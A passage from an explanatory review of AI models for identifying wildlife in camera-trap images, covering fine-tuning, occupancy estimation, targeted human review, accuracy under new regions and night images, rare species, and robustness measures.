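With the long list, zero-shot accuracy fell by more than half, while the fine-tuned models lost much less because they had learned which species visit the camera. Most project teams know roughly which species live nearby, so 37.8% understates the accuracy they would get. But with a short list, the model can't report an unexpected species, which may be the most important thing a camera can record.

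The last column shows a drawback of fine-tuning. The model trained on all intervals did best on common species but worst once the test included rare ones. Jeon and colleagues suspect that it adapted too closely to the common species and lost some of BioCLIP 2's ability to recognise others.

### Predicting whether the model will work

An ecologist would like to know how accurate zero-shot labels will be at a new camera before relying on them. Jeon and colleagues tried to predict this from the model's confidence, measured as its highest probability for each image, averaged across the camera's images. Confidence was moderately correlated with accuracy, but too many cameras departed from the pattern for it to be a reliable predictor.

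Labeling a small sample is more dependable. If the true accuracy is around 80%, checking 100 random images will usually give an estimate within about 8 percentage points. It will reveal little about rare species, though, because the sample may contain none of them.

The team also asked whether a user could tell when to update a model. They tested two rules on a set of cases in which updating helped half the time and hurt the other half. One rule used the model's confidence, and the other used how far new images were from earlier ones in CLIP's embeddings. Both made the right choice only 47% to 48% of the time, no better than chance. The choice matters a lot because updating lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 65.3% in the cases where it hurt.

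Stopping training early may also be a mistake. At eight cameras with more than a year of images, models that stopped training after the first quarter of the intervals averaged 73.1% on later images. Models with no fine-tuning averaged 76.2%, and models that stopped after three quarters averaged 82.7%. These averages cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

### Adapting a model to a region

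A group that can't label images for every camera can fine-tune one model for a whole region. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, did this for the United Kingdom, where conservationists need to tell native red squirrels from invasive grey ones. He started with DeepFaune, an open classifier for European wildlife that labels both as "squirrel". DeepFaune uses an image encoder trained without text, so this study is evidence about what adaptation requires, not about the benefits of learning from language.

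Fergus trained the model to recognise 28 kinds of animal, using 42,719 cropped images from an archive collected over a decade. Training the final classifier took 48 minutes on one graphics processor. Repeat runs used less than 4 gigabytes of its memory, which suggests an ordinary consumer card would be enough.

He then tested it on 20,212 images from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project. Version 1.3 in the table uses the same training method but starts from a newer DeepFaune model.

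| Model | Correct at species level (%) | Correct when broader groups count (%) | Empty frames labelled as animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK 1.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 29.7 |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.3 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 29.7 |
| DeepFaune 1.5.0 | 56.5 | 91.4 | 11.3 |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0 | 73.4 | 7.4 |

Fine-tuning gave users the species names they needed, but it didn't make the model better at recognising animals. When "squirrel" counted as correct for a grey squirrel, the original DeepFaune did at least as well as the UK versions. SpeciesNet lost many points by giving labels such as "rabbit and hare family", but it was the least likely to report an animal in an empty frame. Both UK versions made that mistake on the same 848 frames, because the detector had marked an animal and their classifiers had no "empty" label to reject it.

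With a random tenth of the crops, about 150 per class, the model trained in 22 minutes and was about as accurate as with all of them. But that tenth came from the whole archive, so it probably included many places and seasons. A project with 150 pictures of each animal from a single camera shouldn't expect the same result.

Like the method that worked on StreamTrap, Fergus's method changed only part of the encoder and showed the model rare classes more often during training. These precautions may help explain why his fine-tuning didn't cause the collapse that Jeon and colleagues saw.

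### Rare animals

Suppose a survey has 10,000 images and 10 of them contain the target species. A model detects the species in 90% of the images that contain it and gives a false alarm on 2% of the others. It will produce 9 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so the share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{0.9\times 10}{0.9\times 10+0.02\times 9{,}990}\approx 4.3\%$$

For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

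The same model could still be very useful to someone who checks its alerts. She would look at about 209 images instead of 10,000 and find 9 of the 10 that matter.

In Fergus's test, only three of the 20,212 images showed a muntjac, a small deer introduced to Britain from Asia. Version 1.2 of his model missed all three and wrongly labelled 91 other images as muntjac. Its false-alarm rate for muntjac was still less than half a percent, which would look excellent in a table of results. Version 1.3 was more accurate overall, but it labelled 242 images as muntjac, all wrongly, and 203 of them showed roe deer.

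### How image errors affect occupancy

Ecologists often care less about individual images than about occupancy, the proportion of sites where a species occurs. Counting the sites with a photograph of the species gives too low a figure, because an animal can live nearby without passing the camera. An occupancy model corrects for this by using repeated observations, such as one for each week. Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, give the standard version:

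$$z_i\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(\psi_i),\qquad f_{ij}\mid z_i\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(z_i\,p_{ij})$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the species occurs at site *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and $\psi_i$ is the probability that it does. $f_{ij}$ records whether the camera detected the species in week *j*, and $p_{ij}$ is the chance of a detection if the species is there. If that chance is 30% each week, a camera at a site where the species is present will miss it in all of five weeks about 17% of the time. The pattern of detections across weeks lets the model estimate $p_{ij}$ and allow for sites where the species was present but never detected.

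The formula doesn't allow for false detections. If $z_i$ is 0, then $f_{ij}$ must be 0, so a single detection is treated as proof that the species is present. Suppose the 10,000 images in the rarity example came from 200 cameras, with 50 images each. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a camera with no target animals has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. An ecologist who used the alerts without checking them would conclude that a rare species lived at most of the sites.

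Tabak (2026), in *Which camera-trap images to review?*, measured errors of this kind on four fully labelled surveys from the United States, South Africa and Malawi. Where SpeciesNet could recognise the local animals, occupancy estimates based on its labels alone differed from those of a full human review by 0.06 to 0.12 on average. For a species at 40% of sites, an error of 0.12 would mean an estimate of 28% or 52%. In Malawi, the average error was 0.24. SpeciesNet also missed Canada lynx and nyala, an African antelope, and averaging over species can hide such failures.

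### Choosing which images to review

Checking a random quarter of the images and counting only those as detections gave errors of 0.16 to 0.24, worse than using SpeciesNet's labels unchecked where it could recognize the animals. Random review wastes effort because an occupancy model needs only one confirmed detection of a species at a site each week. If a camera photographs deer 40 times in a week, confirming one picture is enough.

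In Tabak's procedure, a person first reviews two capture events from each camera. The program then lists each combination of species, site and week that nobody has confirmed, and the person checks the highest-confidence suggestion for each. After every round, the program retrains a classifier on the project's own species. The initial review can reveal animals that SpeciesNet doesn't recognise, which may be why the procedure worked for the lynx.

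Reviewing 15% to 27% of the images in this way brought the average error down to 0.04 or less. At first, the reviewer confirmed 0.6 to 1.0 new combinations per event. The rate dropped below 0.2 after the reviewer had confirmed 92% to 98% of the combinations, so Tabak recommends stopping when a round yields fewer than one new combination per five events. He simulated the reviews from existing labels, so the results don't include mistakes a tired reviewer might make. The results are also for SpeciesNet, and BioCLIP 2 might miss different species.

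Reviewing the least certain images first, a common strategy for improving classifiers, did little better than random review. An image can be hard to classify without affecting the occupancy estimate, for example when another picture from the same week has already confirmed the species.

Haucke and colleagues offer an alternative that uses the classifier's scores as evidence instead of treating each label as right or wrong. Let $\ell$ be the logarithm of how many times more typical a score is of images with the species than of images without it. The score then multiplies the odds that the site is occupied by

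$$(1-p)+p\,e^{\ell}$$

For example, suppose the detection chance *p* is 0.2 and the score is 20 times as likely in images with the species as in images without it. The odds of occupancy then rise by a factor of 4.8, so a 30% probability would become 67%. Accepting the label unchecked would have raised it to 100%.

Their method, ACORN, also chooses which camera-days to review by how much each is likely to reduce uncertainty about occupancy and related quantities. With SpeciesNet's scores, the median species needed at most 50 reviews to come close to the results of full labelling, compared with up to 125 when people reviewed the highest scores first. The team estimates that this would cut review time per species from 125 to 3.5 hours. They tested only the 25 most common species in the camera-trap dataset, so the savings may not apply to rare ones.

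### Searching for behaviour

A vision-language model can take a description such as "a deer feeding" or "a fawn suckling" as a query, whereas a fixed species classifier can't report behaviour. *Can we identify animal behaviours from camera traps* (Dussert, 2025) tested whether several models, none trained for the task, could tell if animals in images from the French Alps were eating, resting or moving. The best, a generative model called CogVLM, was right for 96% of the images. Leaving the words "camera trap" out of the question made results worse, as did adding the name of the species.

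Dussert and colleagues also used the answers to chart when animals eat, rest and move during the day. These charts overlapped by more than 90% with charts made from human labels. They show when a behaviour happens rather than how often, so they would look much the same if the model missed a fifth of feeding at every hour.

Searching video for specific events is much harder. In *Prompting-MammAlps*, Gabeff, Maquignaz and colleagues (2026) worked with a behavioural ecologist to write 135 queries, such as "A juvenile red deer suckling", and matched them to 18 hours of camera-trap video from the Swiss Alps. They scored each search by F1, which combines the share of results that are relevant with the share of relevant videos found. If a search finds half the relevant videos and a quarter of its results are relevant, it scores 0.33.

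The best zero-shot model averaged 0.18 on the 113 queries that all the methods could attempt, even though the team used labelled videos to choose the model's cut-off for each query. The tests covered only a few open models that process a small number of frames per video, so larger models may do better. Fine-tuning one of the tested models on the Alpine videos raised its score from 0.17 to 0.26.

The team's own system reached 0.37. It uses a trained video model to record each animal's species, age, sex and actions. A language model then turns the query into a short program that searches those records. When the researchers replaced the video model's records with human annotations, the score rose to 0.89. The language model therefore translated most of the queries correctly, and the main difficulty was recognising what the animals were doing.

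A project that wants to track a single attribute over many images may do better to train a specialised classifier. Cohen and colleagues used one to score the body condition of deer from 1 (very thin) to 5 (plump). After training on 2,869 labelled images, it scored 104,464 others in about 40 minutes, which would have taken a person more than five months.

The researchers combined the classifier's scores with human ones in a model that treats both as imperfect measurements of the deer's true condition. The results linked better condition to green, open habitat and showed that males were in better condition than other deer during the mating season. The researchers had only 92 human scores to calibrate the classifier on these images, so the findings depend heavily on its errors being similar across habitats.

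## What happens with new places, cameras and rare species?

Images from a new site can differ from a model's training images in several ways at once. The camera may take blurred or infrared pictures, the background may be unfamiliar, and some animals may belong to rarely photographed species.

### Clear photographs and camera-trap images

Many camera traps have no reliable internet connection, so a model may have to run on a small computer near the camera. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) tested four general models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which might be small enough for this, and BioCLIP, which has about 300 million. They used clear photographs from iNaturalist and images from six camera-trap collections. The models chose from 96 species, so random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

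| Model | Clear photographs (%) | Camera-trap images (%) | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 89.0 | 71.0 | 18.0 (10.4–25.6) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56.5 | 34.2 | 22.3 (16.8–27.8) |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 39.2 | 22.8 | 16.3 (11.2–21.5) |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.7 | 25.2 | 11.5 (6.3–16.7) |
| Gemma3 4B | 30.5 | 18.2 | 12.3 (7.5–17.1) |

BioCLIP's scores are for images cropped to the animal, while the other scores average over cropped images, whole frames, and whole frames with a box drawn around the animal. This makes little difference to the comparison, since the best general model scored 54.5% and 32.0% on cropped images alone. The answer format matters more for the weakest models. BioCLIP always picks a name from the list, but the smallest Qwen model gave no usable answer to 48.7% of the camera-trap questions, compared with at most 3% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

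The study doesn't show that BioCLIP's drop equals that of Qwen, the best general model, although Zhou and colleagues describe the two as statistically indistinguishable. With only 200 images of each kind, the published intervals are compatible with Qwen's drop being anywhere from 14 points larger than BioCLIP's to 5 points smaller. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because the width of Qwen's interval is what 600 separate photographs would give, but its 600 answers come from three versions of the same 200.

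BioCLIP may also have been trained on some of the test photographs. Its training set, TreeOfLife-10M, includes many iNaturalist pictures, and Zhou and colleagues don't discuss overlap. Any overlap would raise BioCLIP's score on clear photographs and exaggerate the drop from that score. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) found such overlap with BioCLIP 2, whose training data included 57% of the identifiable photographs in the paper's iNaturalist bird benchmark.

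On camera-trap images, accuracy fell by similar amounts for species, genus and family. If these images had lost only fine details such as an eye-ring, the models should still have named the family about as well as before. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the images were harder to read in general, because of blur, darkness and animals partly out of the frame. They repeated the test on 18 species, with 20 images of each kind per species, and accuracy fell again. A different mix of species therefore can't explain the result, though a change of background still could.

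The general models misidentified different species for different reasons. They identified mule deer correctly only 3.1% of the time, usually confusing them with a close relative, which suggests that they couldn't tell similar species apart. They identified aardvarks correctly 17.1% of the time, but their wrong answers were scattered across unrelated animals. This suggests that they had learned little about what aardvarks look like.

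Without a list, the general models sometimes invented scientific names, which made up 9.6% and 5.9% of their answers in two sets of images. Most of these names combined a real genus with a made-up species, but in some the genus was made up too. Gemma invented names three to eight times as often as the Qwen models. A program can find invented names by looking them up in a taxonomic database, as Zhou and colleagues did, but this misses the more common mistake of giving a real name to the wrong animal.

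The general models were also slow. On a laptop, BioCLIP took 0.57 seconds per image and the largest Qwen model averaged 30 seconds, with one image in ten taking more than 103 seconds. At those rates, 10,000 images would take BioCLIP about an hour and a half and Qwen about three and a half days. The team timed only 40 images per model. The largest Qwen model also needed more graphics memory than the laptop had, so it might run faster on a suitable field computer.

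### Training in Africa, testing in the United States

A model can also fail when it is used on images from a place it wasn't trained on. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained several models on camera-trap images from the Serengeti and tested them on images from the south-western United States. One was CLIP with an adapter, a small trainable module that adjusts the embeddings while CLIP stays fixed. This model correctly classified 84.8% of new Serengeti images but only 16.2% of one set of American images.

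That difference doesn't measure geography alone, because the African test has 46 categories and the American one has 16, most of them different animals. Testing each model on the same American images before and after its African training gives a fairer comparison.

| Model | Accuracy as released (%) | Accuracy with an adapter trained on African images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.7 | 16.2 |
| Long-CLIP, which accepts longer texts | 37.6 | 18.7 |
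| BioCLIP | 14.5 | 8.6 |

Training the adapter on African animals roughly halved CLIP's accuracy on American ones. The adapter had evidently learned adjustments that suited the Serengeti but reduced accuracy elsewhere. BioCLIP's low starting score may be due to the labels. Some of the American categories are as broad as "bird" and "rodent", and Tao and colleagues had already found BioCLIP weak on broader groups.

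Santamaria and colleagues also trained adapters on American images and tested them on the same categories at new cameras. CLIP with an adapter scored 79.5% at the cameras it had trained on and 69.1% at the new ones. The original CLIP, which had trained on neither set, also scored 4.5 points lower at the new cameras. Their images are probably harder, so only about 6 points of the 10-point drop seem to come from the unfamiliar locations.

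### Using descriptions to reduce dependence on the background

Santamaria and colleagues' model, WildIng, adds a written description of each photograph. Photographs of a coyote in a desert at noon and in a wood at night look very different, but an accurate description of the animal's ears, muzzle and coat would be much the same for both. If the model compares that description with a description of the species, the background shouldn't affect the result.

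The method has several steps. ChatGPT first writes short descriptions of each species, and a text encoder turns them into embeddings, which the program averages to get $t_c$ for species *c*. For each photograph, Long-CLIP's image encoder produces an embedding *v*. LLaVA, a generative model, then describes the animal in the photograph, following instructions to mention only its appearance. The text encoder and a small trainable network turn this description into another embedding, *l*. The score for species *c* is

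$$s_c=\alpha\cos(v,t_c)+(1-\alpha)\cos(l,t_c)$$

where cos is the cosine similarity and $\alpha$ sets the balance between picture and description. The best value was 0.5, which weights them equally. Santamaria and colleagues trained only the small network, using the African images, and left the encoders unchanged.

The table shows the results on two sets of American cameras, along with simpler versions of the method.

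| What the program compares | First set (%) | Second set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture with short prompts such as "a camera trap image of a coyote" | 46.7 | 37.2 |
| Picture with ChatGPT's descriptions | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA's description with ChatGPT's descriptions | 33.6 | 26.7 |
| Both picture and LLaVA's description with ChatGPT's descriptions (WildIng) | 50.1 | 40.0 |

WildIng did best on both sets, but it beat the untrained model with short prompts by only about 3 points. The 30% improvement in the paper's abstract is over BioCLIP, which had unusually low scores on these images. Another model, WildCLIP-LwF, scored 43.7% and 40.2%. It was also trained on the African images, using a method that penalises forgetting what CLIP already knew. On the second set, preserving CLIP's original knowledge therefore worked as well as adding descriptions.

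Descriptions helped only when they were good. When Llama, Qwen or Phi wrote the species descriptions instead of ChatGPT, WildIng's accuracy fell below 30% on the first set and below 23% on the second, far worse than with short prompts. LLaVA described one animal as a horse, which led to a wrong answer, and wrote vague or unrelated text about blurred images. WildIng reduces the problem of changing backgrounds in camera-trap images but makes the model more dependent on clear pictures.

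### Night images from three regions of Japan

Many wild animals are active at night, so camera traps often record them in infrared, without colour. For *SATOYAMACT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) assembled 12,642 cropped images from three Japanese regions where farms and forest intermingle. About 76% are infrared. To see how well classifiers work in a new region, the team trained them on two regions and tested them on the third. The table shows the percentage accuracy for each region when it was left out of training. It covers five common species, including sika deer and wild boar.

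| Encoder | Mie | Shizuoka | Wakayama |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP, unchanged | 83.9 | 81.6 | 59.3 |
| BioCLIP, fine-tuned | 86.1 | 93.4 | 62.8 |
| Encoder trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned | 88.4 | 95.7 | 72.5 |
| DINOv2, unchanged | 97.5 | 95.5 | 80.3 |

Wakayama was the hardest region for every model. No model closed the gap, and neither did training methods designed to cope with distribution shift. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the data rather than in the choice of model. But the choice of model clearly mattered, since replacing BioCLIP with the image-only DINOv2 cut the error rate in Wakayama from 40.7% to 19.7%.

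The equipment also differs by region, since the Mie images are photographs and the others come from video. When the team used only video, Wakayama still scored 53.1% and Shizuoka 83.6%, so equipment can't be the only cause of the gap between regions.

Training on images from the same region helped the fine-tuned model. In another test, the team held out one camera position in Wakayama at a time and trained on the region's other positions. The fine-tuned ImageNet encoder scored between 78% and 98%, compared with 72.5% without training data from Wakayama. A classifier on BioCLIP's unchanged embeddings scored between 47% and 76%, no clear improvement on its earlier 59.3%. Those embeddings may not have kept enough detail from the dark images for local labels to help.

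To isolate the effect of night images, Inoshita and colleagues tested recognition of a single species, the sika deer. A model trained on daytime colour images recognised 63% of deer in infrared images, while one trained on infrared images recognised 75% of deer in colour images. This may be because a model trained on colour images can rely on the deer's brown coat, which infrared doesn't show, while a model trained on infrared images has to use shape, which is also visible by day.

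The worst errors in Wakayama were hard to spot because the model was confident. It labelled some hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs as sika deer and assigned those labels probabilities of 97% to 99%. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, adjusts all of a model's probabilities by one factor so that they better match its accuracy. It reduced the average gap between probability and accuracy in Mie and Shizuoka but increased it in Wakayama, from 8.8 to 14.7 percentage points. A user who had checked the model's confidence at familiar sites would have been misled about how far to trust it at the new one.

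Confidence still helped decide which images people should review. When the team accepted only the more confident half of the labels in Wakayama, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 81.5%. For every 1,000 images, a person would check 500, and the other 500 would still contain about 93 errors. In Mie, the same rule would leave about 7 errors.

A site may also have species that the classifier wasn't trained on. Inoshita and colleagues tested whether low confidence could reveal them. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model is less confident about a random image of an unfamiliar species than about a random image of a familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.96 in Mie, 0.84 in Shizuoka and 0.66 in Wakayama, where it was also worst at naming familiar animals.

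### Rare and newly described species

In 2026, a conservation group in Colombia used ChatGPT to help identify animals in its camera-trap images. ChatGPT suggested that a small marsupial, *Metachirus myosuros*, was a relative of the raccoon found only from Mexico to Panama, even though the prompt said the image came from Colombia. It also gave an older name to a porcupine that scientists had recognised as a separate species only in 2025.

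Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, followed up these cases by testing GPT-5.2 on 10,000 iNaturalist photographs of species known to occur in Colombia. He chose 2,000 photographs each of amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles. In the prompt, he told the model that the animal was seen in Colombia and required it to give a family, genus and species. He gave it no list of names and no option to decline.

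GPT-5.2 named the correct species in 9.5% of the photographs. Accuracy was 18.9% for reptiles, 17.2% for mammals, 4.5% for birds, 4.0% for fishes and 2.6% for amphibians. Paez Salamanca gave each genus within an order the same chance of selection, whereas someone photographing animals at random would mostly meet common species, so these figures don't estimate accuracy on a typical wildlife photograph.

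The paper doesn't give overall accuracy for genus or family, but it does report how close the wrong answers were. When GPT-5.2 got a mammal's species wrong, it still named the right family a median of 31.2% of the time across families. For fishes, the figure was 1.8%, and a median of 18.8% of the wrong answers weren't fish. A wrong species in the right family may still get the photograph to the right specialist, but identifying a fish as something other than a fish probably won't.

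GPT-5.2 identified species more accurately when they had more public photographs. Paez Salamanca counted each species' verified iNaturalist records worldwide and found that accuracy stayed low until a species had hundreds or thousands of them. He then fitted a model with both the number of records and the year when scientists formally described the species. For mammals, the odds of a correct answer were about three times as high for each standard deviation increase in records, on a logarithmic scale, and about 70% lower for each standard deviation increase in the year of description. For amphibians, neither effect was statistically clear, perhaps because GPT-5.2 identified so few of them correctly.

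The paper's estimates for rarely photographed species are hard to reconcile with its raw results. It estimates 41% accuracy for mammals with close to the fewest records, but accuracy for mammals averaged 17.2% and rose with the number of records. The fitted curves give more weight to answers that GPT-5.2 marked as confident, but even if every confident answer about a mammal were right, the weighted average would be only about 23%. The general trend of accuracy rising with the number of records is more trustworthy than these estimates.

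The trend doesn't prove that more photographs would improve the answers. GPT-5.2's training data are secret, and iNaturalist records only approximate how often a species appears online. Well-photographed species may also be easier to identify because they are large, distinctive or live near people. Paez Salamanca saw similar patterns when he repeated the test with Claude and Gemini models. He takes this to mean that switching to another AI product won't be enough, Kyoseva (2026) reports in *New study maps where AI species identification fails*.

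### Scores with and without a list of names

GPT-5.2's 9.5% is not directly comparable to the 56.5% that a much smaller Qwen model achieved on clear photographs. Qwen chose from 96 names, while GPT-5.2 had to produce a scientific name unaided for animals from 1,690 species. Camera traps had also photographed the 96 species often enough for them to be included, whereas the Colombian sample contained many obscure species.

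*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* asked 18 open models for common names on the same images, with and without a list of options. They averaged 64.5% with four names to choose from and 3.9% without them. Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap. A model that could pick the right name for about 53% of the images and guessed at random on the rest would score 64.5%. The wrong options were chosen at random from the same class, such as birds, so they were often easy to rule out. A model needs much less knowledge to pick "vesper sparrow" from a list with a penguin, a parrot and an owl than to produce the name itself.

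A bird test by Lawrence and colleagues falls between these extremes. BioCLIP chose from 3,651 bird species and was right 17.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which were given no list, scored 12.7% and 10.4%. At genus level, the scores rose to 57.0% for BioCLIP, 52.8% for Gemini and 45.6% for GPT-5. Using range maps to rule out species that don't live near where the photo was taken improved accuracy for every model. This is an easy remedy for mistakes like the one in Colombia, though it also rules out any species that has spread beyond its mapped range.

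Allowing GPT-5.2 to decline to answer would have been more realistic, but might not have prevented many errors. The bird benchmark includes 3,253 photographs that can't be identified to species, for example because the possible species differ mainly in their songs. The models were barely better than chance at telling these photographs from identifiable ones. For the generative models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could move the rate of declining from 3% to 23%.

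GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's latest model, so 9.5% may underestimate what the best current models can do. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tests the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on CUB and iNat21. Its comparison across taxonomic levels uses true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether newer models are better at naming rare species unaided.

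### Effective robustness

A drop in accuracy is an awkward measure of robustness because it depends on a model's starting accuracy. In the field study, BioCLIP lost a fifth of its accuracy on camera-trap images and the largest Qwen model lost two fifths, which makes BioCLIP look more robust. Qwen looks more robust when we compare error rates, because its error rate rose to 1.5 times its original level (from 43.5% to 65.8%), while BioCLIP's rose to 2.6 times (from 11% to 29%).

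Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure called effective robustness. It asks whether a model does better on new images than its accuracy on familiar ones would predict:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\right)$$

Here *f* is the model and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to the results of ordinary models. The curve is usually close to a straight line when each accuracy *p* is plotted as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, however much its accuracy drops.

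CLIP became known for its high effective robustness. Radford and colleagues compared it with the older network whose ImageNet accuracy it had matched. On sketches of ImageNet categories, the older network scored 25.2% and CLIP scored 60.2%. Differing ImageNet accuracy can't explain this 35-point gap.

The field study gives no sign of a similar advantage for BioCLIP. A line fitted to the four general models predicts that a model with 89% accuracy on clear photographs will score about 67% on camera-trap images. BioCLIP scored 71%, and sampling error alone could explain the 4-point difference. This is only a rough check, because four models are too few for a reliable line and BioCLIP's accuracy lies well outside their range. On this evidence, BioCLIP's training made it more accurate on both kinds of image without clearly making it more robust.

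For someone choosing a model, accuracy in the new place matters more than effective robustness. In the Japanese test, DINOv2's error rate rose from an average of 3.5% in Mie and Shizuoka to 19.7% in Wakayama, a much larger relative increase than BioCLIP's. DINOv2 was still the better choice for Wakayama because it made half as many errors there as BioCLIP.

### Explanations from the training data

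CLIP differed from earlier networks in its use of captions, its loss, the size of its training set and the variety of its images, so any of these could have made it robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). In one test, they collected the original web captions for several hundred thousand ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the captions and another on the usual labels. The captions gave no real gain in robustness. They concluded that the diversity of CLIP's images was the main cause and that language contributed little directly. Captions may still help indirectly, because they make it possible to train on varied web images that nobody has labelled.

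Diversity doesn't guarantee enough examples of any particular thing. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in the training data of CLIP-style models and compared the counts with zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of frequency:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}n$$

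where *n* is the number of training examples of a concept, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Suppose each tenfold increase adds 10 points. A species with 100 pictures would then need 900 more to gain 10 points, and another 9,000 to gain the next 10. For an animal that people have photographed only 50 times, those pictures don't exist. The Colombian results fit this pattern, although Paez Salamanca could count only public records, not training images.

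Large training sets may also contain pictures very similar to the test images, which would make a model look more robust to unfamiliar images than it is. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024) removed the training images closest to several robustness tests, until the rest were no more similar to the tests than ImageNet's training images are. They then trained CLIP again. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches weren't the main reason for CLIP's robustness.

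A later study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), removed whole styles of image from the training sets, such as drawings and other renditions, rather than only close matches. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on renditions, so a large part of CLIP's apparent robustness came from having the same style in its training data. The two results are compatible because CLIP needs sketches in its training data but not near-copies of the test sketches.

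Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and how does CLIP enable domain and compositional generalization?*, controlled which styles appeared in the training data and which categories appeared in each style. Models needed training on many styles to recognise objects in a new one. But they could still fail to recognise a familiar category in a familiar style if the training data had shown that style only with other categories. If the same holds for wildlife, adding infrared images of deer may not be enough to teach a model to recognise hares in infrared. The training set might need night images of many species, even if it has plenty of daytime photographs of each.

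The fieldwork from 2026 supports some of these conclusions. DINOv2's results in Japan show that a model can do well in a new region without learning from text, which agrees with Fang and colleagues. The African adapters show that narrow training can harm a model that started with varied data. Radford and colleagues had seen a milder effect. When they trained a classifier on CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on images from other sources fell slightly.

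### Misleading backgrounds

Varied training images can still contain misleading patterns, such as the snow in most photographs of polar bears. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds. One version of CLIP recognised about 98% of polar bears on snow but only 71% on grass. Larger encoders and cleaner training data helped, but adding more web data didn't. The team used a CLIP model to find backgrounds that caused errors, so CLIP probably fails this way less often than these results suggest.

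The background can also help to identify a species. Zhou and colleagues found that their general models did slightly worse on cropped images (31.7%) than on whole frames (33.9%), perhaps because the background helped to narrow down the species. The difference is small, and cropping may have removed parts of some animals. If the models use the background, it will help them when animals appear in their usual habitat and may hurt when they don't, for example when a forest species starts visiting farms.

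Cropping therefore only partly solves the problem. The Serengeti and American images in the WildIng study were already cropped, and the adapters trained on them still failed. Light, camera type and typical poses also differ between places, and cropping does not remove those differences.

When models judge whether two photographs show the same individual animal, overall resemblance can influence them more than distinguishing markings. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* tested this with animals such as leopards and zebras. In the hardest version, the photographs of different animals matched closely in pose, lighting and background, while those of the same animal looked as different as possible. Of the 18 models, 17 did worse than chance. A specialist model for recognising individual animals had done well on easier pairs, but it also did worse than chance on zebras in this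 version, even though the photographs showed the stripes that distinguish one zebra from another.

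## Does the approach carry over to medicine, satellite images and factory inspection?

People who work with skin lesions or circuit boards could reuse this approach by giving a trained model new words, but this works only if the model has already learned the new field's features and vocabulary. They could instead repeat the training method with images and text from their own field. This doesn't depend on what a model learned elsewhere, but some fields lack suitable images and text.

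### One trained model in many fields

*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) tested general models on 100 datasets, including medical scans, aerial photographs and factory pictures. The models had to draw a box around each object and name it. The team looked for concepts that are uncommon on the web and for labels that mean little by themselves, such as acronyms and scientific names.

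The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A model scores well if it finds most of the objects, places its boxes accurately and gives higher confidence scores to correct detections than to wrong ones. In the table, GroundingDINO is a detector that locates objects matching a given text, while Gemini and Qwen are generative models. The written instructions describe each category as a guide for human annotators would.

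| Model and what it received | Plants and animals | Aerial | Industrial | Medical | All 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO, names | 28.2 | 21.8 | 10.3 | 2.1 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, names | 22.4 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions | 9.9 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions and example images | 15.6 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, names | 10.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
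| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, instructions | 14.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, instructions and example images | 14.5 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| GroundingDINO, fine-tuned on 10 examples per category | 40.8 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 17.9 | 33.3 |

Given only names, every model did best on plants and animals and worst on medical images. The datasets are public, so some of the test images may have been in the models' training data, but that would only have raised these low scores.

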